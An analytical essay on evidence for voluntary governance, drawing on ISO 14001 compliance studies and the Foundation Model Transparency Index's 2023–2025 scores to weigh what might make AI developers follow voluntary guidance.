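ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management, much as ISO/IEC 42001 is for AI. To follow it, a facility reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, assigns responsibilities and prepares to correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but certification normally involves an outside audit, which the facility must repeat every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

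*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined whether certified facilities broke air pollution law less often. The study covered 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001, and measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each spent out of compliance.

They dealt with selection bias in two steps. First, they estimated how likely each facility was to seek certification, given its size, past violations, inspections, emissions and state laws. Then they estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for unmeasured qualities, such as a conscientious manager, that might affect both. They also controlled for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996, mostly before ISO 14001 existed.

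Certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or just under two months over the two years. This is a large effect, since the average facility spent about 2.7 months out of compliance, but the estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about a week to nearly three and a half months.

The correction relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to be certified. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that air pollution rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, and seldom limit how much a facility emits. One objection is that facilities with high emissions may also be harder to run lawfully. The results held without the assumption, but dropping it makes the method depend more on the statistical model being correct.

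Potoski and Prakash think ISO 14001's management system helps companies that break rules out of ignorance, while its audits deter those that would break them knowingly. They had no direct evidence of how the standard worked, but if they are right, it addresses both the first and last reasons for failure.

Audits may explain why ISO 14001 and Responsible Care had different results, but the two programmes also differed in their costs and reputations. The two studies also measured different outcomes, one compliance and the other pollution, and a company can obey every rule and still pollute heavily. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a later book by Prakash and Potoski, partly addresses this problem by reporting that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average. The case for audits is therefore fairly good, but nobody has isolated their effect by requiring them for only half of a programme's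 members.

The study also examined safe harbours, which roughly half the states gave to companies that found violations through their own audits and promptly disclosed and corrected them. Potoski and Prakash found no sign that facilities in those states were more likely to get certified, and the facilities spent six percentage points more of their time out of compliance. These states may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that protection made companies careless. But legislators shouldn't assume that legal protection will encourage companies to come forward.

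In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through.

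Short and Toffel studied which facilities kept a promise they had made, which partly avoids the problem that better companies may be more likely to make one. Regulators' choices about whom to inspect could still bias the results. If the findings carry over to AI, the EU AI Office's requests for information may do more to make signatories follow its code than further explanation of the text would. Voluntary guidance would also have the least influence on the companies that most need it.

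Affordability is the least tested of the four reasons, since none of these studies varied the cost of compliance. Only 4% of the facilities in Potoski and Prakash's sample had a certificate, but the others may have been able to afford one and decided it wasn't worth the money. A government could test this among small AI developers by offering a random half of them free outside testing. If that half then followed the guidance much more often than the other half, cost was probably the obstacle.

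### A transparency index as a before-and-after test

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rare case in which researchers published detailed criteria for AI companies and then repeatedly measured the companies against them. Foundation models are large models that other products build on. A team of academics scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the computing power used for training or the risks it considered. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant to encourage companies to share more information, and its list of indicators also worked as guidance because companies could see exactly what to publish.

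| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 derived from old ones, 55 new |
| Source of the information | Researchers searched public documents | Companies sent reports | Seven companies sent reports; researchers compiled the other six |

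The rise in scores in 2024 looks like a success. All eight companies that the team scored in both years improved, by 19 points on average, so a different set of companies can't fully explain the rise. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits the index and other interventions with driving improvements.

There is good evidence for part of this claim. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the reports they prepared for the index, and they probably would not have published all of it that spring otherwise. But the researchers had contacted the companies, asked for reports and discussed the scores with them. Publishing the criteria without these requests or the public ranking might have led to much less disclosure. Companies also earned some points easily, for example by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

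The fall in 2025 is equally hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made several indicators stricter, so a company that changed nothing could lose points. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to improve.

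The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney entered the index with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Finally, the share of companies that agreed to send reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Taking part raises a company's score, because companies know about disclosures that outsiders miss. After the researchers sent out draft scores in 2025, companies' corrections and additions helped raise the average by nearly ten points. Anthropic and Mistral sent reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and their scores fell by 5 and 37 points respectively.

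A change in the criteria can't explain all of the decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

The index also offers some evidence about why companies leave indicators unmet. The researchers sent every company its draft scores, so companies probably did not leave indicators unmet out of ignorance. One company declined to send a report because its team was too busy. But IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can satisfy nearly the whole list, and several of the companies that scored far below it are very rich, so they are probably unwilling rather than unable to disclose more. Wan and colleagues similarly conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. IBM may have less to lose by disclosing its methods than a company competing to build the most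 capable model.

Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, though selection bias could easily explain this.

The researchers could get a clearer answer by randomising the indicators instead of the companies. They could write 100 new indicators, announce 50 chosen at random, and score every company on all 100 at the start and a year later. Suppose companies satisfied 40% of each half at the start, then 52% of the announced indicators and 43% of the others after a year. The nine-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of announcing the indicators, because new laws, stricter scoring and changes in the group of companies should affect both halves about equally. It might still exaggerate the gain in overall openness if companies neglected the unannounced indicators to work on the announced ones.
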